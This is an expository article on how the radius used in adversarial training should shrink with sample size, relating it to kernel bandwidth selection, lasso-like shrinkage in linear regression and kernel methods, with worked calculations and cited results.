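# Choosing the adversarial perturbation radius from the sample size

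## What the perturbation radius does and why sample size matters

Adversarial training fits a predictive model so that small changes to its inputs do little damage to its predictions. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimizes the average loss when each training input is moved to the worst point within a chosen distance ε, called the training radius. When the aim is accuracy on ordinary inputs, the right radius depends on how much data there is. A radius that stabilizes a model fitted to a hundred examples can make a model fitted to a million less accurate.

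The method comes largely from computer vision, where researchers had found that changes too small for a person to see could make an accurate neural network mislabel an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it in the form that later work has mostly kept, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation. For n training examples (Xᵢ, Yᵢ), a model f and a loss ℓ, the problem is

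min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ max { ℓ(f(x′), Yᵢ) : ‖x′ − Xᵢ‖ ≤ ε }.

Training alternates between the two parts. With the model held fixed, a few steps of gradient ascent move each input towards higher loss without changing its label, and after every step the algorithm returns the input to its ball of radius ε if it has left. Then an ordinary training step updates the model on the moved inputs. For a neural network, the inner search finds only a local maximum, whereas statistical theory usually assumes the exact maximum. Mądry and colleagues, however, restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the local maxima had very similar losses.

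For a linear model with squared loss there is nothing to search for. Moving an input a distance ε along the weight vector w changes the prediction by ε‖w‖, no other move of that length changes it more, and the adversary picks whichever direction enlarges the error. The worst-case loss on one example is therefore

(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖)².

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren et al., 2025) proves the same formula for kernel methods, which fit a linear model to transformed inputs, provided the perturbation acts on the transformed inputs. If an example has an error of 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 2, a radius of 0.1 raises its loss from 0.25 to 0.49. For the same error and radius, the loss rises more for steeper models, which have a larger ‖w‖. At ε = 0 the extra term vanishes and the fit is ordinary least squares. Once ε is large enough, the best choice is w = 0, a flat function that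 ignores its input.

### Two reasons to perturb

People train this way for two different reasons, and sample size matters differently in each.

The better-known reason is defence against an attacker who can change each test input by up to r, the attack radius. The aim is a low adversarial risk, which is the expected loss when every new input moves to the worst point within r. The attacker's abilities determine r, and collecting more training data does not change it. Experiments in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) use radii of 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), where each radius limits the change to any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), the training radius need not equal the attack radius but typically does, and researchers have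 picked the sizes arbitrarily for each dataset.

The other reason is regularisation. In this case nobody attacks the model, and the aim is to lower clean risk, the expected loss on new, unperturbed inputs. Here ε acts as a penalty strength to tune, and it can shrink as the sample grows. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a radius proportional to 1/√n for this purpose and a fixed one for defence. They compared the two on Abalone, a standard dataset for predicting the age of shellfish from body measurements. Scores are R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, and a negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the mean.

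| Training method | R², no attack | R², each input value changed by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, ε proportional to 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Adversarial, ε fixed at 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Adversarial, ε fixed at 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | −0.16 |

The fixed radius of 0.1 lowers the clean score by a third and more than doubles the score under attack. The training radii are distances in the kernel's feature space, so they are not on the same scale as the attack. This is only one dataset, but it shows that the best radius depends on which risk you want to lower.

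### Smoothing bias and statistical error

Why should a radius meant for clean data shrink at all? A model with a single parameter is enough to see it. Let y = θx + noise, where x is +1 or −1 and the noise is +σ or −σ, all equally likely, and suppose the data are unlimited. If the fitted slope is w, the residuals have size σ + (θ − w) or σ − (θ − w). Adding εw to each, squaring and averaging gives

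(σ + εw)² + (θ − w)²,

and the slope that minimises this is w = (θ − εσ)/(1 + ε²), for small ε. With θ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training settles on a slope of 0.941 where the truth is 1. The missing 0.059 is smoothing bias, the error that remains with unlimited data because the perturbation flattens the fit.

Statistical error comes from having only n noisy examples. In this model, ordinary least squares misses the true slope by about σ/√n, which is 0.05 at n = 100 and 0.005 at n = 10,000. This error drops below the smoothing bias at around 70 examples. If the radius is still 0.1 past that point, the bias it causes is the main source of error, and more data will not reduce it.

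Classifiers also have a smoothing bias, which affects the position of the decision boundary. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the adversarial solution under unlimited data with the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. Under their conditions on the data, the two boundaries are within order ε of each other if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and within order √ε if it may have corners. Imaizumi (2023), in *Sup-norm convergence of deep neural network estimator for nonparametric regression*, found that ordinary adversarial training of neural networks for regression can be inconsistent, meaning that its error may not tend to zero as n grows.

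### The bandwidth calculation

Statisticians met this trade-off in local averaging long before adversarial training. Local averaging estimates an unknown function f at a point x by averaging the labels of the training points within a distance h of x, called the bandwidth. A larger h averages out more of the noise but blurs f more. Working out the best h takes two assumptions, which also appear throughout the theory of adversarial training.

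One is Hölder smoothness, a number β that measures how regular f is. For β up to 1, |f(x) − f(z)| ≤ C‖x − z‖^β for some constant C. For larger β, f must have continuous derivatives up to order k, the largest whole number strictly below β, and the derivatives of order k must satisfy the same kind of inequality with exponent β − k. On the unit interval, √|x − ½| has β = ½, and |x − ½|, which has a kink, has β = 1. The function |x − ½|^1.5 has β = 1.5 because its derivative behaves like a square root near ½.

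The other is an input density bounded away from zero, which means inputs appear everywhere in the domain with at least some minimum frequency. If 10,000 points are spread evenly over the unit interval, about 100 land between 0 and 0.01. If the density is instead 2x, which falls to zero at the left end, only about one lands there, so an average over that stretch would use about one label.

Now the calculation. Let the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions. A neighbourhood of width h has volume of order h^d, so it holds about n·h^d training points, and averaging that many noisy labels leaves a variance of order 1/(n·h^d). For the bias, lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the argument at β = 1. Every point in the neighbourhood has a true value within Lh of f(x), where L bounds the slope of f, so the average of those values is also within Lh of f(x). For other β up to 1 the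 same step gives h^β. Beyond β = 1 a plain average no longer takes full advantage of the smoothness, and statisticians fit a small polynomial in each neighbourhood, which leaves only the remainder of a Taylor expansion, again of order h^β. The expected squared error is then of order

h^(2β) + 1/(n·h^d).

The first term grows with h and the second falls. They are equal when h^(2β+d) = 1/n, so the best bandwidth is

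h of order n^(−1/(2β+d)),

and the squared error at that bandwidth is of order n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

With β = 1 and d = 2, and ignoring constants, the bandwidth h is n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, h is 0.1, each neighbourhood holds about 100 points, and the variance and squared bias are both 0.01. At n = 100,000,000, h is 0.01 and both terms are 0.0001. Keeping h at 0.1 for this larger sample would make the variance negligible but leave the squared bias at 0.01, so the total error would be about fifty times as large. Shrinking h too fast, to 0.001, is as bad because it leaves 100 points in each neighbourhood and a variance of 0.01. In lecture slides, Wei Li of Syracuse University calls these mistakes over-smoothing and under-smoothing.

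The bandwidth shrinks slowly as the sample grows, and more slowly in high dimension. With β = 1, halving it takes 16 times as much data when d = 2 and 4,096 times as much when d = 10. In ten dimensions the rule gives a bandwidth of 0.46 at n = 10,000, which is nearly half the width of the cube and hardly local. The exact optimum also depends on L and the noise variance, which are not known in advance, so the formula gives only the rate of shrinkage and the constant has to be chosen from the data.

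### The best possible rate, and margins in classification

The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over a whole class of problems. For functions of smoothness β, it is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, recover this rate as the r = 0 case of a result about attacked inputs, and they also show that a small enough attack radius leaves it unchanged. With β = 1 and d = 2, no procedure, neural or otherwise, can guarantee a squared error that falls faster than n^(−1/2) for every function in the class. A procedure may still do better on some of them. For example, if f is constant, the mean of all n labels has a squared error of order 1/n.

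Classification needs one more idea. Write η(x) for the probability that an input at x has label 1. The Bayes classifier predicts 1 where η(x) is at least ½, so an estimate of η can be quite poor without changing any prediction, as long as it falls on the correct side of ½. Trouble comes only where η is close to ½. The margin condition limits how much of the input distribution lies there: for some α > 0 and constant C,

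P(|η(X) − ½| ≤ t) ≤ C·t^α for every t > 0.

Suppose X is uniform on the unit interval. If η(x) = x, then η(x) is within 0.01 of ½ for 2% of inputs, and α = 1. If η(x) = ½ + 4(x − ½)³, which flattens out as it crosses ½, then η(x) is that close to ½ for 27% of inputs, and α = ⅓. If η jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, η(x) is never close to ½, and the condition holds for every α.

Suppose an estimate of η is off by at most t everywhere. The resulting classifier can disagree with the Bayes classifier only where |η − ½| ≤ t. Those inputs have probability at most C·t^α, and disagreeing at any one of them adds at most 2t to the error probability there, so the excess error is at most 2C·t^(1+α). Substituting t = n^(−β/(2β+d)), the size of the regression error at the best bandwidth, gives n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), which shrinks faster with n when α is larger. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification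 under Adversarial Attacks*, cite this as the classical minimax rate for clean classification, and it is the part of their result that does not involve the attack.

### Training on noisy copies

The connection between local averaging and training a network on perturbed inputs is exact when the perturbations are random noise. In the early 1990s, several groups were training networks on copies of the data with random noise added, hoping to reduce overfitting. Holmstrom and Koistinen (1992) explained in *Using additive noise in back-propagation training* that picking a training example at random and adding noise of size h to it amounts to drawing a sample from a kernel density estimate, the smooth distribution that results from replacing each data point with a bump of width h.

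A companion paper, by Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, works out which function a network trained on such copies approximates. Suppose a noisy input lands at x. The chance that it started from training example i is proportional to K((x − Xᵢ)/h), where K is the density of the noise. The best prediction at x is therefore the average of the labels with those chances as weights,

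Σᵢ K((x − Xᵢ)/h)·Yᵢ / Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ)/h).

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard form of local averaging. The noise level is its bandwidth, so it should shrink as the sample size n grows.

Their simulations are consistent with this. In one, a network with 40 weights learned a sine curve from noisy points. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the squared distance from the true curve at n = 40 was 0.0218 with plain training and 0.0104 with noisy copies; at n = 80 it was 0.0076 and 0.0053. The noise level selected by cross-validation fell from 0.149 to 0.114. In the other, a four-dimensional problem with two classes, training sets of 44, 88 and 176 examples gave error rates of 28%, 26% and 21% with plain training and 19%, 16% and 15% with noise. The lowest possible error rate was 12%. The selected noise levels fell by 8 to 10% each time the data doubled. A common rule of thumb for Gaussian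 data makes h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which is the bandwidth formula with β = 2. In four dimensions, it predicts a fall of 8% per doubling. Kernel regression did better than the noise-trained network on the sine curve but worse on the classification problem.

Noise does not always help, and Holmstrom and Koistinen did not claim to have proved that it does. What they did prove is consistency under certain conditions. Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, extended the result to networks that estimate a whole probability distribution for the output, and there the noise level has to satisfy

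h → 0 and n·h^d → ∞,

where d counts every coordinate that receives noise. The first condition removes the smoothing bias. The second keeps the number of points per neighbourhood growing, which rules out shrinking h as fast as n^(−1/d). In their experiments a constant noise level helped when data were few and then stopped improving while the shrinking schedules carried on. Which schedule did best depended on the data: n^(−1/(4+d)) on a distribution close to Gaussian, and the faster n^(−1/(1+d)) on a mixture of several Gaussians.

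### A maximum is not an average

ε can't simply replace h in the discussion above, because random noise averages over the neighbourhood, while an adversary takes the worst point in it. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effective target under noise as the true target convolved with the noise density, which is a weighted average. No such formula describes the adversarial case in general.

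The two effects also differ in size. When the loss is expanded around a training point, the first-order term cancels for random noise, because the noise is as likely to push one way as the other. Rothfuss and colleagues write the remaining penalty as h²/2 times the sum of the loss's second derivatives. An adversary always pushes in the direction that increases the loss, so the first-order term remains and the penalty is about ε times the size of the gradient. In the one-parameter model above, noise with standard deviation 0.1 would give a slope of θ/(1 + 0.1²) = 0.990, while an adversary with radius 0.1 gives 0.941. At 0.01 the slopes are 0.9999 and 0.995. Cutting the standard deviation or radius tenfold therefore cuts the noise bias a hundredfold but the adversarial bias only about twelvefold, so a schedule that suits one need not suit the other.

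Peng and Yang's estimator is local and has a bandwidth. They contrast it with adversarial training, which minimises a worst-case loss over the training set, and leave open whether adversarial training reaches the same rates. In *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression*, Zhang and Li (2023) analysed both kinds of perturbation when the perturbations are small. They found that either kind can lead to worse generalisation than plain kernel regression if regularisation is unsuitable, but to better generalisation if it is suitable.

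Part of the bandwidth argument does carry over, at least for very flexible models. Neighbouring training points in d dimensions are roughly n^(−1/d) apart. If ε is much smaller than that, most of the balls of radius ε around the training inputs do not overlap, and a flexible enough model can take the value Yᵢ throughout ball i. Its adversarial training loss on those points is then zero, and it has fitted all of their noise. A linear model cannot do this in general, because it uses the same weight vector at every point. A radius of order 1/√n can therefore still regularise a linear model, even though it is smaller than the spacing between the points when d > 2.

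## Linear regression with a radius of order one over root n

For a linear model you can write out the effect of the training radius exactly, and the rate 1/√n follows from a few lines of algebra. The worst-case loss formula given earlier for Euclidean perturbations holds for any norm that limits the perturbation Δ, once the dual norm ‖w‖∗ replaces the length of w. The dual norm is the largest value of w·Δ when ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1, so a perturbation of size ε can enlarge the absolute residual by up to ε‖w‖∗, and

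max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of (y − w·(x + Δ))² = (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖∗)².

For Euclidean perturbations, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w. An ℓ∞ perturbation can change each input separately by up to ε, so the adversary moves every input by the full ε and the dual norm is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. For w = (1, −2) and ε = 0.1, the Euclidean adversary adds 0.22 to the absolute residual and the ℓ∞ adversary adds 0.3.

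Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, multiply out the square and average over the training set, which gives

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + 2ε‖w‖∗ · (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − w·xᵢ| + ε²‖w‖∗².

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second penalizes the size of w, with strength 2ε times the mean absolute residual. When there is noise, this mean is positive even at the true coefficients. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, so the penalty near the true coefficients is about 1.6εσ‖w‖∗, which is first order in ε. Without noise, the second term is zero at the true coefficients, and only the much smaller ε² term remains.

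### One feature

Take a single standard normal input x, a true coefficient of 1 and Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, give a formula for the expected worst-case loss under Gaussian inputs and noise. For w ≥ 0 it reduces here to

1 + (1 − w)² + ε²w² + 2√(2/π)·εw·√(1 + (1 − w)²).

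At ε = 0.1 the minimum is at w = 0.917, so the smoothing bias is 0.083. As in the earlier one-parameter model, this bias stays the same as n grows, while the standard error of ordinary least squares falls, here from 0.1 at n = 100 to 0.01 at n = 10,000.

For small ε, the bias is close to 0.8εσ because the squared error's pull towards 1 and the penalty's pull towards 0 balance there. The standard error is σ/√n, so the noise level σ cancels and the ratio of bias to standard error is 0.8ε√n. This ratio stays constant as n grows only if ε is proportional to 1/√n.

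| n | Standard error | Bias, ε = 0.1 | Bias, ε = n^(−1/3) | Bias, ε = n^(−1/2) | Bias, ε = 1/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.008 | 0.00008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.0000008 |

Without noise, the minimum in this example is at exactly w = 1 for every radius up to about 0.8, so the bias disappears.

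Making the bias shrink at the same rate as the standard error does not make the estimate better than ordinary least squares. With one relevant feature and plenty of data, the perturbation adds bias and removes almost no variance, so ε might as well be zero. A positive radius is useful when there are many coefficients and most of them are zero, or when there are too few examples to estimate them all. Javanmard and colleagues studied Euclidean perturbations in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. They found that adversarial training lowers clean risk when there are fewer examples than coefficients, and raises it when there are many more.

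### Radii that are too small or too large

When d exceeds n, a linear model can usually fit the training data exactly, and in infinitely many ways. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove that below a certain radius adversarial training returns one of these exact fits, the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest ‖w‖∗ of them all. Every positive radius up to the threshold gives this same solution. Write X for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, and assume its rows are linearly independent. The threshold is

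1 / (n · maxᵢ |αᵢ|), where α maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

They explain the sharp threshold with a single training example that has y = 1 and an input of length 1. If the model predicts a, the loss is (|1 − a| + ε|a|)², and between a = 0 and a = 1 the expression in brackets equals 1 − (1 − ε)a. If ε is below 1, this decreases until a = 1, so the model fits the example perfectly. If ε is above 1, it increases from a = 0, so the best prediction is 0. Ridge regression, which adds λ‖w‖₂² to the squared error, instead predicts 1/(1 + λ), so it approaches a perfect fit only as λ shrinks to zero. In simulated data with 60 examples and 200 features, the training error of the adversarial fit dropped abruptly at the predicted threshold.

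At the other extreme, the fit is w = 0 if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁,

where the norm in the numerator is the one that limits the attack. To see why, start at w = 0 and take a tiny step v. The squared errors fall by (2/n)(Xᵀy)·v in total, while the perturbation adds (2/n)ε‖y‖₁‖v‖∗. The largest possible value of (Xᵀy)·v is ‖Xᵀy‖‖v‖∗, so once ε reaches the ratio above, no step lowers the loss. In the one-feature example with plenty of data, the ratio is about 0.89.

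### Likeness to lasso and ridge

Between the two thresholds, adversarial training behaves much like older shrinkage methods. The lasso adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error and tends to set some coefficients exactly to zero. Training against an ℓ∞ adversary also penalizes ‖w‖₁, and training against a Euclidean adversary penalizes the same norm as ridge. The 2023 paper plots the coefficients as the penalty varies on a standard dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables, and the curves for the lasso and ℓ∞ adversarial training are almost indistinguishable.

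The main difference is that the adversarial penalty multiplies the norm by the mean absolute residual, which changes with w. This mean stays constant if the inputs have mean zero, all the labels are positive and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its label in size. Every residual is then positive, so their mean is the mean label. The paper proves that each ℓ∞ adversarial solution meeting these conditions is also a lasso solution for some λ, although no formula converts ε to λ. The equivalence holds approximately for large n if the input distribution is symmetric around zero. At large radii, Euclidean adversarial training stops resembling ridge because its solution becomes exactly zero, which ridge never reaches.

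### Why the radius need not depend on the noise level

Suppose y = Xθ + e, where θ holds the true coefficients and e is the noise. The natural measure of error on the training inputs is the average squared distance between fitted and true predictions, (1/n)‖X(ŵ − θ)‖₂². For ℓ∞ perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁, this error is at most

8ε‖θ‖₁ · (‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ‖₁).

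The corresponding bound for the lasso is 8λ‖θ‖₁, provided λ exceeds 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. If the noise becomes ten times larger, so does the required λ, so choosing λ requires knowing or estimating σ. The required ε does not change, because e appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

The 1/√n rate comes from the same ratio of the largest entry of Xᵀe/n to ‖e‖₁/n. If no entry of X exceeds M in absolute value and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, each entry of Xᵀe/n is normal with standard deviation at most Mσ/√n, and the largest of the d entries is of order Mσ√(log d/n). The average ‖e‖₁/n is close to 0.8σ. Dividing cancels σ and leaves a radius of order M√(log d/n), which shrinks as 1/√n and grows slowly with the number of coefficients d. For fixed M and ‖θ‖₁, the error bound is then of order σ√(log d/n), as for a lasso tuned with knowledge of σ. Ribeiro and colleagues later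 extended the noise-free choice of radius to kernel methods, and confidence-region arguments in distributionally robust optimisation give the same rate in n.

Not knowing σ makes this bound weaker than the lasso bound when the noise is small. The second term, 80ε²‖θ‖₁², does not depend on the noise, so it remains when σ is close to zero, whereas the lasso bound with a well-chosen λ goes to zero with σ.

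A radius of this size also avoids the interpolation problem when n is large. An interpolator reproduces every noisy label, so its predictions on the training inputs are wrong by exactly the noise, and its error there is about σ². The error bound at this radius tends to zero, so it eventually falls below σ², and the fitted model can no longer be an interpolator.

### A default radius

The theory gives a radius that depends on the actual noise, which nobody observes. Since its scale doesn't matter, you can simulate it. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, draw many vectors e of n independent standard normal values, compute

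‖Xᵀe‖ / ‖e‖₁

for each, and use the 95th percentile as the default. By the condition for a zero fit, this is the radius at which labels consisting of pure Gaussian noise would produce a model with all coefficients zero 95% of the time.

The numerator uses the norm that limits the attack, so for ℓ∞ perturbations it is the largest absolute entry of Xᵀe. The denominator is always the ℓ1 norm of e, the sum of its absolute values. The paper's appendix omits the denominator's subscript in one formula, but the condition for a zero fit shows that it must be the ℓ1 norm. Using the Euclidean norm instead would make the radius about 0.8√n times too large, and it would not shrink as n grows.

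With ℓ∞ perturbations, n = 100, d = 10, and independent inputs scaled to have variance 1, each entry of Xᵀe is roughly normal with standard deviation √100 = 10. The largest of the ten entries, in absolute value, has a 95th percentile of about 28. The absolute values of 100 standard normal draws sum to about 80, so the default radius is about 28/80 = 0.35. At n = 10,000 it is about 0.035. The radius depends much less on the number of inputs. With n = 100, going from 10 inputs to 500 raises it only from 0.35 to 0.49.

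This radius shrinks coefficients strongly. In the one-feature calculation the bias was about 0.8εσ, which is roughly 2.8 standard errors at ε = 0.35 and n = 100. The radius removes most of the irrelevant coefficients but shrinks the relevant ones by about that much. The theory supports the 1/√n rate, but the constant comes partly from trial and error. The error bound includes a factor of 3, which the 2025 paper drops from its default because the smaller radius worked better in practice. The 2023 experiments on wheat genetics had used a factor of 0.5 for the same reason.

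In a prediction task on 504 lines of wheat, the default radius gave an R² of 0.35 and a cross-validated lasso gave 0.38, but their ranges over resampled data overlapped widely. Ribeiro and colleagues also attacked the test inputs of seven regression datasets with r = 0.2, and the adversarially trained model did better than the lasso on all seven. The gap was widest on Abalone, where its R² was 0.18 against −0.37 for the lasso, and narrowest on diamond prices, at 0.64 against 0.61.

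### Three rates of shrinkage

*Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation* (Xie and Huo, 2025) considers radii that may shrink faster or more slowly than 1/√n. It sets ε = η·n^(−γ) for a constant η and derives the limiting distribution of the estimate ŵ as n grows with d fixed. The result covers generalised linear models, including linear and logistic regression, and assumes that the loss is convex and smooth, that certain moments are finite and that no input is a linear combination of the others. There are three cases.

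- **γ > 1/2.** √n(ŵ − θ) has the same normal limit as without adversarial training. The perturbation shrinks too fast to have any effect.
- **γ = 1/2.** The error still shrinks at the rate 1/√n, but its limit includes a bias. A coefficient whose true value is zero has a positive probability of being exactly zero in the limit.
- **γ < 1/2.** The error shrinks only at the slower rate n^(−γ), and n^γ(ŵ − θ) tends to a fixed, non-random vector. The bias has swamped the noise.

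The limit at γ = 1/2 is easy to work out for linear regression with independent inputs of variance 1. For a relevant coefficient, the error multiplied by √n is a normal variable with standard deviation σ, shifted by 0.8ησ in the direction that shrinks the estimate towards zero. For an irrelevant coefficient, it is the same kind of normal variable moved towards zero by 0.8ησ, or set to exactly zero if it was already within that distance. The probability of exactly zero is 58% when η = 1 and 89% when η = 2. Euclidean perturbations also shift the normal distribution but never put positive probability on zero, so sparse problems call for an ℓ∞ adversary.

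At η = 1 the shift raises the mean squared error of a relevant coefficient by 64% and lowers that of an irrelevant one by 77%. The perturbation therefore reduces the total error if more than about 45% of the coefficients are zero.

Xie and Huo simulated a linear model with three relevant inputs out of ten and a logistic model with two out of ten. They fixed η at 1 and measured the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

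| Radius | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| n^(−1/2) | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| 1/n | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, n^(−2/3) | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

They describe γ = 1/2 as the best choice in general, but the linear results do not support that for estimation accuracy. The radius 1/n had the lower error at every sample size, even though seven of the ten coefficients were zero and the limit calculation favours 1/√n. In logistic regression, 1/√n beat 1/n at every sample size. For each model, they used the first n points of the simulated data at every sample size, and they tried only one value of η, so these results are weak evidence about which schedule is better in general.

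An estimator that can set coefficients to zero may still fail to select the right variables. With seven irrelevant inputs and η = 1, the limiting probability that all seven coefficients are zero is 2%. At η = 3 it is 89%, but the relevant coefficients shrink by about 2.4 standard errors each. Xie and Huo prove that for γ = 1/2 the probability of selecting exactly the right set stays below 1 however large n becomes.

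They state the same for γ < 1/2, arguing that a non-random limit cannot have a positive probability of being zero. This looks too strong, because the non-random limit can itself be zero. With independent inputs, an irrelevant coefficient stays at zero as long as the average product of its input and the residuals, which is of order σ/√n, is smaller than about 0.8εσ. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, this condition becomes almost certain to hold as n grows. A slower schedule can therefore select the right variables, but the coefficients it keeps are less accurate.

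Their own remedy is a two-step method called adaptive adversarial training. The first step is an ordinary fit, and in the second the adversary can move input j by up to ε divided by the absolute value of its first-step coefficient. It therefore disturbs inputs that seem irrelevant much more than those that seem to matter. For γ strictly between 1/2 and 1, the method selects the right variables with probability tending to 1 and has no bias in the limit. With independent inputs of variance 1, its total variance (scaled by n) is σ² times the number of relevant inputs, compared with σ²d for ordinary least squares. In the simulations, it had the lowest error of the four methods at the largest sample size for both models.

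### More inputs than examples

Those limits hold d fixed. Xie and Huo's 2024 paper treats the opposite case, d > n, and sharpens the 2023 error bound. If only s of the d coefficients are nonzero, and ε is a constant of about 5.5 times √(log d/n), then with high probability the error on the training inputs is of order

s·log d / n.

The new bound matches the minimax rate for sparse linear regression up to a logarithmic factor. Quadrupling the sample size quarters this bound but only halves the earlier √(log d/n) bound, so the relative improvement grows with the sample size.

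The faster rate needs stronger assumptions. The noise is Gaussian, the inputs are fixed, each column of X has length at most √n, and the noise level and the size of θ are bounded. X must also satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. When d > n, some nonzero changes to the coefficients leave every prediction unchanged, and the condition rules out any such change concentrated on just a few coefficients. More exactly, if at least a quarter of the total absolute change falls on some set of s coefficients, the predictions must change by at least a fixed proportion of the size of the change in the coefficients. Two nearly identical columns of X violate the condition, since raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount hardly affects the predictions. The 2023 bound needs neither sparsity nor this condition.

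To test the rate, the paper simulates data with 500 inputs, eight of which have nonzero coefficients, and repeats the simulation five times at each sample size from 50 to 400. On logarithmic axes the error falls with a slope of about −1, as predicted, though n varies only by a factor of eight. The eight coefficients fill two blocks of four, and a version of the method that limits the perturbation block by block has lower error. Its theoretical error bound is of order (k + g·log L)/n, where L is the number of blocks, g is the number with nonzero coefficients, and k is the number of coefficients in those g blocks. Ignoring constants, the numerator is about 18 here, compared with 50 for the ordinary method.

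The theorem's constant is again conservative. For 500 independent inputs of variance 1 and n = 400, it gives a radius of about 0.68, while the simulated default is about 0.24.

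## Kernel regression: a bound that penalises both extremes of the radius

Kernel methods extend linear regression to curved functions. The kernel k(x, z) measures the similarity between two inputs. Kernel methods represent each input x by a feature vector φ(x), possibly of infinite length, such that the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z) is k(x, z). The prediction f(x) is the inner product of φ(x) with a weight vector f. The norm ‖f‖ measures how rough the function is, so a function that changes sharply over short distances has a large norm.

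Finding the worst input perturbation for such a model is generally intractable, because f(x) is not linear in x. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro and colleagues perturb φ(x) instead, by any vector of length up to ε. The worst-case formula for linear models then applies, and training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| + ε‖f‖)².

### Which input perturbations this covers

Moving an input from x to z moves its feature vector by √(k(x,x) + k(z,z) − 2k(x,z)). If that distance is at most ε, the feature-space adversary can do at least as much damage as the move from x to z. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−c‖x − z‖₂²), the distance is √(2 − 2exp(−c‖x − z‖₂²)), a formula that *A Novel Robust Optimization Model for Nonlinear Support Vector Machine* (2023) also derives. Solving for the input distance, and doing the same for the Laplacian kernel exp(−c‖x − z‖₁), gives the moves covered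 when ε < √2:

- **Gaussian:** ‖x − z‖₂ ≤ √((1/c)·log(2/(2 − ε²)))
- **Laplacian:** ‖x − z‖₁ ≤ (1/c)·log(2/(2 − ε²))

Ribeiro and colleagues write ε where ε² should appear in both formulas, because their derivation omits a square from the feature distance. With c = 1, a feature radius of ε = 0.1 covers input changes of up to 0.071 for the Gaussian kernel and 0.005 for the Laplacian kernel, while the printed formulas give 0.23 and 0.051. For small ε, the covered distance is close to ε/√(2c) for the Gaussian kernel and ε²/(2c) for the Laplacian, so a feature radius of 1/√n covers input changes of order 1/√n with a Gaussian kernel but only of order 1/n with a Laplacian one.

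The feature-space adversary is usually stronger than one limited to the input changes that the ball around φ(x) covers, since most vectors in that ball do not correspond to any input. For example, the bump f(x) = exp(−x²) has norm 1 under the Gaussian kernel with c = 1. At ε = 0.1, the feature-space adversary can change any prediction by 0.1. The limited adversary can change it by about 0.06 where the bump is steepest and by 0.005 at the top. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) had already related the two kinds of perturbation for classifiers and described robustness in feature space as the stronger requirement.

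*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) calls the feature-space boundary in earlier work on classifiers "often over-conservative". Its alternative approximates the input-space problem for small ε by penalising the slope of f at each training input. The paper gives no rule for choosing ε from n.

### A bound based on how well smooth functions can follow noise

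Suppose yᵢ = f₀(xᵢ) + σwᵢ, where f₀ is the true function, σ is the noise level and the noise values wᵢ have mean square 1. Write R for ‖f₀‖, the size of the true function, and f̂ for the fitted function. Clean excess risk here is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − f₀(xᵢ))²,

the same measure of error on the training inputs as in the linear bounds. Statisticians call this setting a fixed design. Ribeiro and colleagues expect the same rates at new inputs but do not prove them.

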